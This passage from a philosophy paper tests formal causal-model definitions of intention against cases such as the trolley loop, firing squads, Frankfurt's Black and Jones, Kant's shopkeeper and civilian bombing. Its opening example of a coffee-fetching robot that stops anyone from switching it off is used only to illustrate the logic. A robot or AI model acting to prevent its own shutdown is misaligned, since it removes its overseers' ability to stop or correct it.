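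Ward and colleagues say that their definition satisfies means-end consistency, and they illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. If one of these steps were sure to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan, so under the definition it intends every step.

The robot avoids the student's problem because having beans doesn't lead to coffee unless the robot also operates the machine. Suppose we reward it with 10 for having beans in the cupboard and 10 for making coffee, and deduct 1 each for getting the beans and operating the machine, so the whole plan earns 18. Doing nothing would earn only 10 if the beans were guaranteed, since nobody would operate the machine, and only 10 if the coffee were guaranteed. The robot therefore intends both, even though the reward for having beans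 is much larger than the deduction for getting them. The definition fails to count an end as intended only if the means would lead to it without any further effort by the agent.

Definitions 4.4 and 6 do break the principle in other cases. Suppose a man moves house to take a better job. The job is worth 15 to him, and the move itself is worth −1. His new commute is a long train journey worth −20, but it gives him time to read, worth 10. Moving is therefore worth 15 − 20 + 10 − 1 = 4. If he were going to have the reading time anyway, staying would be worth 10 and he would stay, so he intends to have the reading time. If he were going to have the long commute anyway, staying would be worth −20 + 10 = −10, so he would still move. If he were going to have both the commute and the new job anyway, staying would be worth 5 and he would stay. But the new job alone would make staying worth 15, so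 that pair is not minimal. The commute is in no minimal set, although he can't have the reading time without it.

It would be strange to fix this by counting the commute as intended, as finding the ends first and then the means would do, because the man would be delighted to have the job without the journey. The verdict about the reading time seems wrong instead. He doesn't move in order to read on the train. The reading makes up for part of the commute, and the guarantee test detects only that he would not move without it. Means-end consistency is plausible for outcomes that an agent aims at, but a test based on whether the agent would still act can also pick out outcomes that only offset a drawback.

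### Hitting and killing on the loop track

How sharply we separate means from their effects matters more when the effect is a death. In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main track before reaching the five people, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the loop, so his presence is necessary for saving the five.

Suppose the agent assigns a value of 5 to saving the five, −1 to the man's death and −0.1 to the act of throwing the switch, so throwing it has a total value of 3.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time. The hit causes both the death and the stop. They then leave out the variable for the hit and let the death itself stop the trolley.

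| Guaranteed without throwing the switch | Model with a separate variable for the hit | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley hits the man | 4, minimal | – |
| The man dies | −1 | 4, minimal |
| The trolley stops in time | 5, minimal | 5, minimal |

The agent's act, values and beliefs about what will happen are the same in both models, but the agent intends to kill the man in the smaller model and only to hit him in the larger one.

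Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use separate nodes for hitting and killing and reach the same verdict as the larger model. They connect this verdict with an earlier finding that people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track than on the ordinary side track, although the same number of people live and die. An intention to harm the man on the loop could explain the difference. But the finding doesn't show which of the two models people use, because in both the person throwing the switch intends to do something to the man on the loop but not to the man on the ordinary track.

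The explanation also depends on treating a hit as harm. We could instead use separate variables for the contact between the trolley and the man's body, which stops the trolley, and the injury that the contact causes. The injury would then be a side effect, like the death, and an agent who uses the man's body to stop the trolley would intend the contact but no harm to him.

The loop can also reproduce the student's problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a man on the side track who plans to blow up ten other people, and say that the agent intends both to kill him and to save the five. This is right on the ordinary track, where the death and the rescue are separate effects of throwing the switch. Suppose instead that he is on the loop, and that we use the smaller model and include the ten lives in the value of his death, making it worth 9. Throwing the switch is worth 13.9. Guaranteeing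 his death would also save the five, so leaving the switch alone would be worth 14, while if only the rescue were guaranteed, leaving it alone would be worth 5. The agent therefore counts as intending to kill the man but not to save the five.

### Whether the variables should be the agent's own

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent". In their view, the smaller model of the loop is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The choice of variables would then describe how the agent sees the situation, so agents who see it differently might well have different intentions. Ward and colleagues likewise take the model to represent the agent's beliefs when they define subjective intention. Compagno similarly says that when someone turns on a stove to heat water, an observer can understand the intention only by using the same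 causal model, in which the stove affects the water.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) offers independent support for such fine distinctions. It argues that an agent can intend one outcome without intending another, even when she knows that neither can occur without the other. In one example, a citizen pays her taxes to avoid legal trouble, knowing that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She intends that her taxes are paid, but she might not intend that they are spent on ceremonies. The paper explains this difference in terms of control, since she decides whether to pay but can't stop the monarch from spending the money.

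Definition 4.4 agrees about the citizen if the model has separate variables for the payment, the ceremonies and the legal trouble. Guaranteeing the payment would remove her motive by keeping her out of trouble, but guaranteeing the ceremonies would not. Two outcomes that always occur together can have different causal roles, as the hit and the death do on the loop track. The definition could not distinguish the payment from the ceremonies if one variable represented both.

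No choice of variables can handle another of their examples. A dental patient accepts a treatment that reduces his chance of losing his teeth from certainty to 50%. They argue that he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance. These are two descriptions of the same value of the same variable, so a definition based on causal models has to treat them alike.

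Even if the variables should be the agent's own, we need a rule for when an agent treats two outcomes as separate. It is too weak to require only that the agent can imagine one without the other, because almost anyone can imagine a man surviving a collision with a trolley. By that standard, hardly anyone who diverts the trolley onto the loop would intend to kill him. A stricter rule would combine two outcomes whenever the agent is certain that one will lead to the other. An agent who was sure that the collision would kill the man would then intend his death. But Carol is just as sure that getting drunk will give her a hangover, so the same rule would imply that she intends the hangover.

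The choice matters less for some legal purposes. English juries may find that a defendant intended a death if it was a virtually certain result of the act and the defendant knew this. Such a defendant could therefore not escape a murder conviction just by claiming to have intended the blow but not the death it caused. But this rule adds indirect intent, and does not settle which outcomes the killer acted to bring about.

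On the loop track, it is reasonable for the verdict to depend on the variables, as long as they follow distinctions the agent really makes. This defence does not work for the student, because both of her models already separate the grades from the job, and she need not be confused about either. If she values good grades for themselves, the original model describes her correctly, and adding a sense of accomplishment gets the right answer by describing her less accurately. The fault lies in the definition, because guaranteeing a cause also guarantees its effects, so the later outcome makes no further difference.

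## Backup causes and backup reasons

If the student's good grades are certain, so is her job. An outcome can also be certain because another cause would produce it if the agent did nothing. Billy, who will throw his rock if Suzy doesn't throw hers, is such a *backup cause*. Bob's building plot, which he would have remembered only if his insurance policy had lapsed, is a *backup reason*. Billy would have produced the same outcome without Suzy, whereas the plot would have led Bob himself to do the same thing.

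Backup causes and backup reasons are both cases of preemption, but they cause opposite problems. With a backup cause, a counterfactual definition may imply that the agent does not intend an outcome that the agent wants and brings about. With a backup reason, it may imply that the agent had two intentions when the agent acted on only one.

### Must an intended outcome depend on the act?

Ward and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule out intention whenever a backup cause is certain to work. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome under their Definition 6, which covers outcomes in particular settings, then the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model (Theorem 7). It follows that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where it would have happened under every policy (Corollary 8).

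"Actual cause" is meant here in Halpern's sense, which allows us to hold other facts fixed, such as Billy's not throwing. But Ward and colleagues hold nothing fixed in their proof. They argue that the outcome must be different under the alternative policy, because otherwise guaranteeing the outcome in that setting would change nothing and the setting would not belong to a minimal set. This is but-for dependence, a stricter condition than the theorem states. If the argument is right, Suzy's throw still causes the bottle to shatter, but she cannot intend it to shatter if she knows about Billy.

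The argument works when the minimal set contains only one outcome. In a larger set, guaranteeing one outcome can disable the backup cause of another. Suppose a sergeant has orders to shoot a prisoner, and a young recruit will shoot him if the sergeant doesn't. The sergeant assigns a utility of 10 to the prisoner's death, 5 to sparing the recruit, and −1 to the act of firing, so firing has a total utility of 14.

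| Guaranteed if the sergeant doesn't fire | Does the recruit fire? | Does the prisoner die? | Value of not firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| The prisoner dies | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| The recruit doesn't fire | No | No | 5 |
| Both | No | Yes | 15, minimal |

The sergeant loses his motive only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so he intends both under Definition 6. That seems right, since he wants the prisoner dead without the recruit having to kill him. But the prisoner dies whatever the sergeant does, so the example contradicts Corollary 8.

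Theorem 7 still holds. If we hold fixed that the recruit doesn't fire and suppose that the sergeant doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so the sergeant's shot is an actual cause of the death. We can repair the general proof in the same way, by holding fixed the other outcomes in the minimal set that we guarantee in that setting, instead of holding nothing fixed. Because the set is minimal, the alternative must become worse when we stop guaranteeing the outcome in question there. So with the other guarantees in place, the outcome must be different under the alternative, as Halpern's definition requires. The corollary can't be repaired in this way, because Ward and colleagues derive it by assuming that a decision is not an actual cause if the outcome would have been the same under every decision. Suzy's throw is a counterexample to that assumption.

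### The firing squad

In most cases with a backup cause, however, the agent has no wish to spare anyone, and the outcome isn't in any minimal set. In *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) use a firing squad as their main example of overdetermination. The soldiers fire together so that no single soldier can disrupt the execution and nobody can tell who fired the fatal shot. Sarmiento and colleagues describe this as using overdetermination to dilute responsibility.

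Suppose one soldier is certain that the others will fire and hit the prisoner whatever he does. Guaranteeing the death adds nothing to the value of holding his fire, because he is certain the prisoner would die anyway. Guaranteeing other outcomes as well doesn't change this, because he, unlike the sergeant, has no influence on whether the others shoot. The death belongs to no minimal set, so he does not intend it under the definition. If every soldier is equally certain, none of them intends the death.

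One can reply that this is the correct verdict, because a soldier who wanted only the death would have no reason to fire. Suppose the death is worth 10 to him and having to fire lowers that value by 1. Firing is then worth 9, and holding his fire is worth 10, because the prisoner dies either way. If he fires, he must have some other reason. Perhaps he would be punished for refusing, which lowers the value of holding his fire to 5. He would hold his fire if he were sure to escape punishment, so he shoots to avoid punishment and not to bring about the death, though he may be glad of it.

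A vengeful soldier might want to take part in killing the prisoner even though the prisoner will die without him. We can model this with a separate variable for whether he takes part. Under the definition, he intends to take part in the killing but doesn't intend the prisoner's death. These results are consistent because he cares about his own role and knows that he can't affect whether the prisoner dies.

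The reply is less satisfying for the squad as a whole, which kills a man although no member intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem about blame. If each of many fishermen justifiably expects the others to overfish, each bears little individual blame for the collapse of the fish stocks. They suggest also treating the fishermen as a single agent, who could have prevented the collapse, and then dividing the blame among them. If we treat the squad as a single agent that wants the prisoner dead, its alternative is that nobody fires and the prisoner lives. The squad therefore intends his death, although still no individual soldier does.

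Soldiers are rarely certain that everyone else will hit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the others will miss. The soldier's shot then adds 2 in expected value by making the prisoner's death more likely, which is more than the disutility of firing. Guaranteeing only the death or only the soldier's escape from punishment would not stop him from firing, but guaranteeing both would, so he intends the death. At a 5% chance, his shot adds 0.5, which is less than the disutility of firing. Guaranteeing his escape from punishment would then be enough to stop him, so escape is a minimal set by itself and he does not intend the death.

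Even at 20%, Definition 6 counts the death as intended only in the settings where the others miss. If they all hit, the definition implies that no soldier intentionally caused the death, even if every soldier wanted the prisoner dead and fired partly in case the others missed.

The result is harder to accept in another example from Sarmiento and colleagues, where two assassins each pour a lethal dose of poison into the same drink. Suppose each acts to kill the victim and thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has poisoned the drink too. In the setting where both do, the victim would still have died if only one of them had, so by Definition 6 neither intentionally causes the death. Definition 4.4, which guarantees the death in every setting, implies that both intend it. This is the better answer about their intentions, since neither knew what the other had done and it didn't affect why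 either acted. Ward and colleagues accept Ashton's requirement that intent should not depend on success, and say that they meet it by using the agent's beliefs. But under Definition 6, whether each assassin intentionally causes the death still depends on whether the other poisoned the drink, which neither knows.

### The Frankfurt case

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a backup cause to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of his example, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones is unsure what Black wants and how persuasive Black is, and in many versions of the example he doesn't know that Black is there. Jones poisons the drink and Smith dies.

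The poisoning caused the death under Halpern's definition, because Smith lives if Jones does not poison the drink and we hold fixed that Black did not in fact persuade Jones to shoot. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also find it reasonable to assume that Jones intended the death. To assess blame, they compare how likely the outcome is under the act and under an alternative, and they reduce the blame if the alternative would have been burdensome. If Black is certain to succeed, the poisoning does not make Smith's death more likely, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, "although he intends to kill him".

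This remark is puzzling if we use the same probabilities for blame and for intention. Suppose the death has utility 10 for Jones, poisoning the drink lowers his utility by 1, and he doesn't mind whether he uses poison or a gun. If he is certain that Black will succeed, poisoning the drink is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 10, so he would leave it alone. Even if some other motive led him to poison it, such as a payment from someone else, he would not intend the death under Definition 4.4, because guaranteeing it would change nothing. If he knows nothing of Black, leaving the drink alone is worth 0 and guaranteeing the death would raise that to 10, so he does intend the death.

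If Jones doesn't mind which method he uses, the remark therefore fits the definition only if the probabilities used for blame differ from his own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this difference because they do not want to excuse a driver who has drunk several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, or a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings. But the driver and the doctor should have known better, whereas nothing suggests that Jones should have known about Black. If we use the beliefs that Jones could reasonably have had, he may have thought that Smith would live unless Jones poisoned him. Jones's degree of blameworthiness would then be 1 instead of 0.

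The definitions also allow a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not discuss, in which Jones knows all about Black but would hate to shoot anyone. Suppose having to shoot is worth −5 to him. Poisoning the drink is still worth 9, but leaving it alone is worth only 10 − 5 = 5. Guaranteeing only the death doesn't change these values. If we guarantee only that Jones never shoots, Smith lives and leaving the drink alone is worth 0. If we guarantee both, leaving the drink alone is worth 10, more than poisoning it. The two outcomes therefore form a minimal set, so Jones intends the death, just as the sergeant does. His degree of blameworthiness is 0, and here we can use his own beliefs to determine both the intention and the blameworthiness.

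### Having a reason and acting on it

An ordinary causal model represents a backup cause as a second route to the outcome, but a backup reason is harder to represent because it concerns why the agent chose the act.

Donald Davidson distinguished between having a reason for an act and acting because of it. In an example quoted in *Willing and Wanting* (Vogelmann 2021), someone wants to save Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Davidson writes, "You may be wrong about which motive made you do it." Such a mistake would be impossible if people always acted on every reason they had.

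In Vogelmann's own example, Mary volunteers at a soup kitchen. She cares about people in need and knows that volunteering will also improve her chances of getting into university, but she volunteers only to help. Suppose each benefit is worth 5 to her and the work subtracts 3. Volunteering is then worth 7, while staying at home is worth 5 if we guarantee one benefit and 10 if we guarantee both. The two benefits are therefore a minimal set, so under Definition 4.4 she intends both to help people and to improve her chances.

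We would get the same answer if she had volunteered only to help her application, or for both reasons. As with Bob, her utilities show which reasons would have been enough, but not which one she acted on. We could give the application a value of 0 because it played no part in her decision, but that would wrongly imply that she would have stayed home if the kitchen had not needed her help.

Vogelmann gives several arguments that people sometimes act on only one of their reasons. We often accept that people did not do something for the money, even if they were glad to be paid. Someone with a rich partner can stay with them for love alone while still caring about financial security. And when we are grateful to a benefactor, we assume that personal gain was not part of their motive, even though we know that they enjoy helping others.

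These examples conflict with what Vogelmann calls the hydraulic model of motivation. In this model, desires combined with beliefs about how to satisfy them push us towards acts, pushes towards the same act add up, and we do whatever we are pushed towards most strongly. Mary's wish to get into university would then be part of what moves her, so getting in would be one of her aims. Minimal sets give the same result, although an expected utility can describe what she would choose without representing a push.

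### Duty and inclination

Interpreters of Immanuel Kant have debated a similar question for decades. Kant describes a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper does the right thing, but that his action has no moral worth because he does not do it from duty. Friedrich Schiller mocked the apparent implication that there is no virtue in gladly helping one's friends. A shopkeeper might also act from both duty and self-interest, when either motive would be enough by itself to make him give the right change.

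Richard Henson suggested in 1979 that Kant might have had two views of moral worth, only one of which requires that no inclination favours the act. As *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork* describes the debate, an act has moral worth on Henson's interpretation if duty would have been enough to produce it. Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that duty must be the primary motive, the one on which the agent acts. Noa Latham later objected that we cannot make sense of an agent who has several motives but is moved by only one. Latham concluded that we should read Kant literally, as holding that an act has moral worth only if duty is the agent's sole motive.

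Henson's condition is the only one of the three that we can check using utilities alone. Suppose the shopkeeper gives up 3 units of utility by being honest, and doing his duty and keeping his customers are worth 5 each to him. Duty alone would have been enough to make him honest, so by Henson's condition his honesty has moral worth. But he would also meet the condition if he had thought only of his customers and duty had been a backup reason, so it looks too weak. Whether he meets it also depends on his circumstances. If he could gain 4 by cheating a customer who will never return, he would give up 7 in total by being honest, and duty would no longer be enough, although he cares about it as much as before.

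To apply Herman's condition, we need to know which motive the shopkeeper acted on, and minimal sets don't identify it. If Latham is right, there is no further fact about which motive someone with both acted on, and it is not a mistake to say that the shopkeeper intends both to do his duty and to keep his customers. The same goes for Mary. So whether the definition is wrong about her case depends partly on who is right about Kant's shopkeeper, or at least about the psychology behind the example.

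The answer matters even to someone who thinks intentions never make an act right or wrong. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, argues that intentions are not in themselves relevant to whether an act is permissible, but accepts that they may show what kind of people we are and whether we deserve praise or blame. Vogelmann thinks we would praise Mary more than Pete, who does the same work only to get into university.

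### Reasons as causes

Davidson himself answers that a person acts on the reason that causes the act. If only Mary's wish to help caused her to volunteer, then she acted on that reason alone. This answer uses a fact that utilities leave out, but it must explain why the other reason had no effect. Mary knew about that reason, it also favoured volunteering, and it would have led her to volunteer if it had been her only reason. Vogelmann objects that saying the second reason was idle because it didn't cause the act doesn't help, just as we would not explain why one of a ship's engines was idle by saying that it didn't move the ship.

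Vogelmann adds an argument in which Mary's volleyball practice moves to the same time as her shift. Suppose, for illustration, that helping people is worth 5 to her after allowing for the work involved, her application is worth 4, and the practice is worth 6. If only the wish to help moves her, she goes to the practice, even though she would judge volunteering to be better because helping and her application are together worth 9. If she thinks it over and volunteers, her application must have started to move her. Vogelmann finds this odd, because Mary has not discovered anything new in favour of volunteering.

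But this is what we should expect of a backup reason. Mary's second reason matters only when the first is not enough, just as Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. It is harder to explain what happens if the practice then moves back to its old time. For Mary to go back to volunteering only to help people, her application would have to stop motivating her, even though she has just taken it into account and still thinks it counts in favour of volunteering. Vogelmann argues that a kind person can weigh all the advantages correctly and still act only for the sake of others.

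Martinez (2024), in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, considers how reasons could work if people themselves, and not just their beliefs and desires, cause their acts. A reason might be a *co-cause*, which produces the act together with the agent. Martinez tests this with the example of Juan, who is on a date when he sees someone collecting for UNICEF. Giving money would both impress his date and relieve suffering, and he gives to relieve suffering. If the only difference between the two reasons is that this one helped cause the donation, Juan seems to have had no control over which one did. Martinez suggests we would then be less inclined to praise him.

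Martinez also discusses accounts that treat reasons as prior causes and accounts that appeal to propensities. Neither idea by itself solves the problem of two sufficient reasons. If a reason first causes Juan to act, and he then causes the donation, we still have to ask which reason caused him to act. If reasons only make it more likely that he will give, both can do so, and we can't tell from the higher probability which one he acted on. Martinez finds none of the causal accounts entirely satisfactory and concludes that believers in agent causation should treat acting on a reason as a basic relation. If that is right, we can't work out which reason someone acted on from a model of causes and utilities, and have to add it to the model as a separate fact.

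Compagno reads Davidson as requiring an agent to have exactly one primary reason, because several reasons would overdetermine the act. Compagno traces this requirement to the assumption that intentions are causes, and objects that an agent can intend several effects of one act, just as an event can have several causes.

This is a good objection to any rule that people can act on only one reason. Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and we don't have to choose between the two deaths. But the objection doesn't show that people always act on every sufficient reason they have, so it leaves Mary's case open. Compagno's own counterfactual test also fails to identify several intended effects when each is sufficient, in the same way as the simple tests.

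### What deliberation could settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a motivating reason as a premise in the reasoning, if there is any, that leads to the act. On this description, the money was Bob's only motivating reason, because nothing else figured in his reasoning.

We can include this in a causal model by adding variables for what Bob thinks about. Let M be 1 if he thinks the fire will bring him the insurance money, P be 1 if he remembers the plot, and B be 1 if he burns the garage. He remembers the plot if and only if he doesn't expect the money, so P = 1 − M, and he burns the garage if either M or P is 1. These equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy. If we hold P fixed at 0 and change M from 1 to 0, he doesn't burn the garage. The prospect of the money is therefore an actual cause of his decision, while the plot played no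 part in it.

However, a cause of a decision need not be a reason for it. Vogelmann describes someone who helps an old lady partly because she resembles the helper's grandmother. The helper might have walked past without the resemblance, so it may even be a but-for cause of the help. But the helper's only aim is to help her. So we would also have to specify which variables represent considerations that the agent took to favour the act.

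Mary's case is more difficult because she knows about both benefits. Following the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, Vogelmann says that people act on the considerations that settle for them whether to act. Sometimes the order of events shows which considerations did so. If Mary had already decided to volunteer when she remembered her application, the application came too late to settle the question. Similarly, in one of Sarmiento and colleagues' examples, two forest fires are heading for a house, and the second arrives just after the first has burned it down.

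Mary might instead have resolved not to let her application influence her. If she means it, she would not volunteer for the sake of her application alone, so it is not a backup reason. We should then give it no weight when modelling this decision, and the minimal set will contain only the help she gives. But she may have resolved to ignore her application only as long as the kitchen needs her. Her application is then a backup reason that she has considered and set aside. We can treat it like Bob's plot, with a variable for whether she lets it count instead of whether she remembers it.

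The hardest case is when Mary considers both benefits at the same time, makes no such resolution, and would have volunteered for either. The closest causal pattern is *trumping*, in which a rival cause runs its full course but does not produce the effect because another cause takes priority. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of a boat stopped by a collapsed bridge when another collapsed bridge blocks the river further on. They consider trumping the least clearly defined kind of overdetermination. We can at least say which bridge the boat reached first, but if Mary thought about both benefits together, there may be nothing comparable to say about her reasons.

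Mary might still say that she did it only to help. In his remark about Charles, Davidson warns against treating such a report as conclusive, but he also assumes that there is a fact the report could get wrong. If neither benefit came first in Mary's thinking and she set neither aside, it is hard to say what that fact could be. Latham's position is then most plausible, and so is the minimal set's result that she intends both.

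## Weaker tests that count any outcome adding to the motive

Applying Definition 4.4 requires searching through sets of outcomes because the test is whether the agent would give up the act. An agent with redundant reasons would still act if one of them disappeared, but would have less reason to. Weaker tests check for this reduction in motive.

### The some-reason test

Kamm (2025) uses a test of this kind in *Intention and Genocide*. Under the Genocide Convention, an act is genocide only if the perpetrator means to destroy all or part of a group "as such", where nationality, ethnicity, race or religion defines the group. A state accused of genocide may reply that its attacks had a military purpose. Kamm answers that an act can be done with several intentions, and that the Convention requires only that one of them be genocidal.

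If an act's not causing an outcome would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to switch to another act that does cause it, then the agent intends the outcome. This may be called the *some-reason test*. The agent might still go ahead for other reasons, but for Kamm this does not show that the outcome was unintended. Under the removal test, the outcome would count as unintended in that case, which is why that test fails with redundant reasons.

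Suppose a state is about to bomb enemy combatants and expects to harm civilians too. Its commanders then learn that the civilians will be safe. If that gives them a reason to switch to a target that is no more useful militarily but where civilians would be harmed, they intended the harm. Kamm admits that a reason is harder to prove when it doesn't change the decision, but records of the discussion might reveal it. The minutes could show that someone objected to an operation because the ethnic group would probably survive it, and that other reasons outweighed the objection.

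### Narrowing the gap

A close relative of Kamm's test uses guarantees instead of removals. An outcome passes the *gap test* if guaranteeing it would narrow the gap in expected utility between the act and the alternative:

EU(a) − EU(a′, with O as under a) < EU(a) − EU(a′).

EU(a) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

EU(a′, with O as under a) > EU(a′).

So an outcome passes if not acting would be better for the agent with the outcome than without it. This comparison doesn't include the value of the act, and therefore leaves out the surplus that makes the simple tests miss redundant reasons.

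Guaranteeing either death raises the value of staying at home from 0 to 50 for Louis, so both deaths pass the test whatever his risk of jail. For the student, the value of not studying rises from 0 to 10 if the job is guaranteed and to 20 if the grades are, so she intends both. An interview between the grades and the job would also pass, because it leads to the job. The ink she uses while revising does not pass. The test requires only one comparison for each outcome, with no search through sets of outcomes.

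In the same notation, Kamm's main condition is EU(a, with O removed) < EU(a). When values add up and the outcome would not happen without the act, both tests ask only whether the outcome has a positive value for the agent. They can disagree when values don't add up, as the skis and the set lunch show:

| Outcome | Value of acting, with and without it | Value of not acting, without and with it | Some-reason test | Gap test | Minimal sets |
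|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus's death (10% risk of jail) | 80, 30 | 0, 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The student's job | 19, 9 | 0, 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The left ski | 9, −1 | 0, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The soup, when either dish is enough | 9, 9 | 0, 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One of three votes | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, a lobbyist gives a dinner that costs 1 and wins the votes of all three members of a committee. Two votes are enough to pass a bill worth 10 to the lobbyist, so the dinner would still yield a net gain of 9 if it won only two. If one vote were certain without the dinner, the bill would still fail unless the lobbyist gave it. If two votes were certain, the lobbyist would have no reason to give the dinner. Each pair of votes is therefore a minimal set, and the lobbyist intends to win every vote.

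Counting an outcome as intended if it passes either of the weaker tests would therefore give the right answer for the skis and the soup, but not for the votes. A single vote matters only when the lobbyist has exactly one of the others, and changing one outcome at a time never produces that situation, so some cases like this one still require the search through sets.

### A bomber who is glad of civilian deaths

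The weaker tests also count outcomes that seem to play no part in the decision. Suppose destroying a factory is worth 100 to a bomber and flying the mission is worth −10. The raid will also kill civilians, and the bomber is mildly glad of this, which adds 1. In total, the raid is worth 100 + 1 − 10 = 91.

If the civilians were going to die anyway, not bombing would be worth 1 instead of 0. The gap would narrow from 91 to 90, so the deaths pass the gap test. They also pass the some-reason test, because the raid would be worth only 90 without them. But under Definition 4.4 the bomber does not intend the deaths. Guaranteeing the factory's destruction is enough to remove the motive, because not bombing would then be worth 100, while guaranteeing only the deaths would leave a gap of 90. The deaths are not pivotal, because destroying the factory makes the raid worthwhile without them and they would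 not make it worthwhile alone.

To apply Kamm's question about switching targets, suppose there is a second factory, just as valuable and just as easy to reach, with nobody living nearby. Bombing it would be worth 90. A bomber who chooses the populated target over this one surely intends the deaths. Definition 4.4 gives the same result if the second factory is in the reference set, since guaranteeing the deaths would raise its value to 91. The tests give different results only when the bomber has just one possible target. That bomber would have chosen the populated factory if there had been a choice, and under the some-reason test this disposition is enough for the deaths to be intended.

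One might object that an agent can be glad of an outcome without acting for it. A manager who moves a meeting to Friday because the room is free may be pleased that a tiresome colleague can't come, without having moved it for that reason. Markoč distinguishes three things that philosophers have looked for when an outcome fails to occur: the agent's plan is thwarted, the agent tries another way of bringing the outcome about, or the agent is disappointed. The bomber would be a little disappointed if the civilians survived, but the plan to destroy the factory would have succeeded.

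This objection is right about feelings, but utilities are supposed to represent choices. If the bomber is pleased by the deaths but would never let them affect which target to bomb, the deaths should have a value of 0, and they fail both weaker tests. If their value is 1, the bomber would choose a target in order to kill civilians whenever everything else was equal, and calling the deaths one of the raid's aims is less strange. But a bomber with only one target has made no choice that depended on the deaths, so the weaker tests show only that the bomber wants them and expects the raid to cause them.

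If we required an outcome to narrow the gap by some minimum share, any threshold that excluded the civilian deaths would also imply that some donors do not intend to save any particular person. The deaths narrow the gap by 1 out of 91, or about 1.1%. Suppose a donor gives 10 to a vaccination programme that saves 1,000 people, and each life is worth 1 to the donor. The donation is worth 990 on balance, so guaranteeing one person's survival narrows the gap by only about 0.1%. Minimal sets avoid this problem because each life is pivotal in a set of eleven. Saving ten people would only cover the cost, and saving one more would make the donation worthwhile.

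The weaker tests do have the advantage of stability. Alice's free pen passes them whether her tax deduction is worth 2.95 or 3.05, whereas under Definition 4.4 she intends to get the pen only if the deduction is worth 2.95.

### Acting because of an effect

An outcome can also be necessary for the act without being one of its aims. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, discusses an example from Kamm's *Intricate Ethics*. A host wants to give a party in order to have fun, but would not give it if that meant cleaning up alone. The host expects the guests to feel indebted and help. Kamm says that the host gives the party *because* the guests will help, but not *in order to* make them help.

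Suppose the fun is worth 10, organising the party is worth −1, and having to clear up alone would be worth −15. The party is then worth 9 overall if the guests help and −6 if they don't. The removal test and the some-reason test therefore imply that the host intends the guests to help. Kamm rejects this conclusion, and Markoč cites the party case as a reason to think such tests give only a necessary condition for intention.

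The gap test gives the answer Kamm wants. If there were no party, there would be no mess, so the guests' help would be worth nothing and guaranteeing it would not narrow the gap. Definition 4.4 gives the same answer. If the host could have the fun without giving the party, not giving the party would be worth 10, so the fun alone is a minimal set, and the help is not in any minimal set.

Liao also describes a host who is running for the board of a country club and gives a party so that the guests will feel indebted and vote for the host. Their sense of debt would be useful even without a party, because it would still bring in votes, so it passes the gap test, as it should.

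Kamm uses the party case to defend diverting a trolley onto the loop track, where it will stop only if it hits the man there. In Kamm's view, the agent turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five people from the front, and hitting the man then solves a new problem, since the trolley would otherwise come round and hit them from behind. Liao objects that nobody in this situation aims to protect the five only from the front. The agent wants to stop the trolley from hitting them from either direction, and hitting the man is a means to that. This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the party case, because having fun is a complete aim, unlike avoiding a collision from one direction.

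Kamm's 2025 paper gives a harder example. Bombing a military facility will also kill civilians, and the community would quickly rebuild the facility if it were not grieving for them. The bombers would call off the raid if the civilians were going to survive, because the raid would then be pointless. Kamm nevertheless thinks the bombers need not intend the deaths, which sustain a military success that the bombing has already produced.

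Suppose that, to the bombers, putting the facility out of action for a long time is worth 100, carrying out the raid is worth −10, and the deaths themselves are worth −1. The total is then 89. Suppose also that the bombs destroy the facility and kill the civilians without either event causing the other.

| Guaranteed without the raid | Value of not bombing |
|---|---|
| The facility's destruction (it is soon rebuilt) | 0 |
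| The civilian deaths (the facility still stands) | −1 |
| Both | 99, minimal |

The deaths fail the gap test, in line with Kamm's verdict, but they belong to a minimal set, so the bombers intend them under Definition 4.4. (If destroying the facility is what kills the civilians, guaranteeing the destruction is enough by itself, and the deaths drop out.)

This case has the same form as the skis, because the bombers need both the destruction and the deaths, just as the skier needs both skis. The match is exact if we make the left ski a slight nuisance to carry and multiply all the skier's values by ten. A definition that uses only causal structure and utilities must then treat the deaths and the left ski alike. Neither is intended under the gap test, but both are under the some-reason test and minimal sets. Anyone who thinks that the skier intends to get the left ski but that the bombers don't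 intend the deaths needs to point to some further fact about the agents.

Kamm suggests asking what the bombers would do if they destroyed the facility and then discovered that the civilians were still alive. If they would not take even an easy, safe and undetectable further step to kill them, then they did not intend the deaths. By contrast, a skier who came home with only the right ski would presumably go back for the left one.

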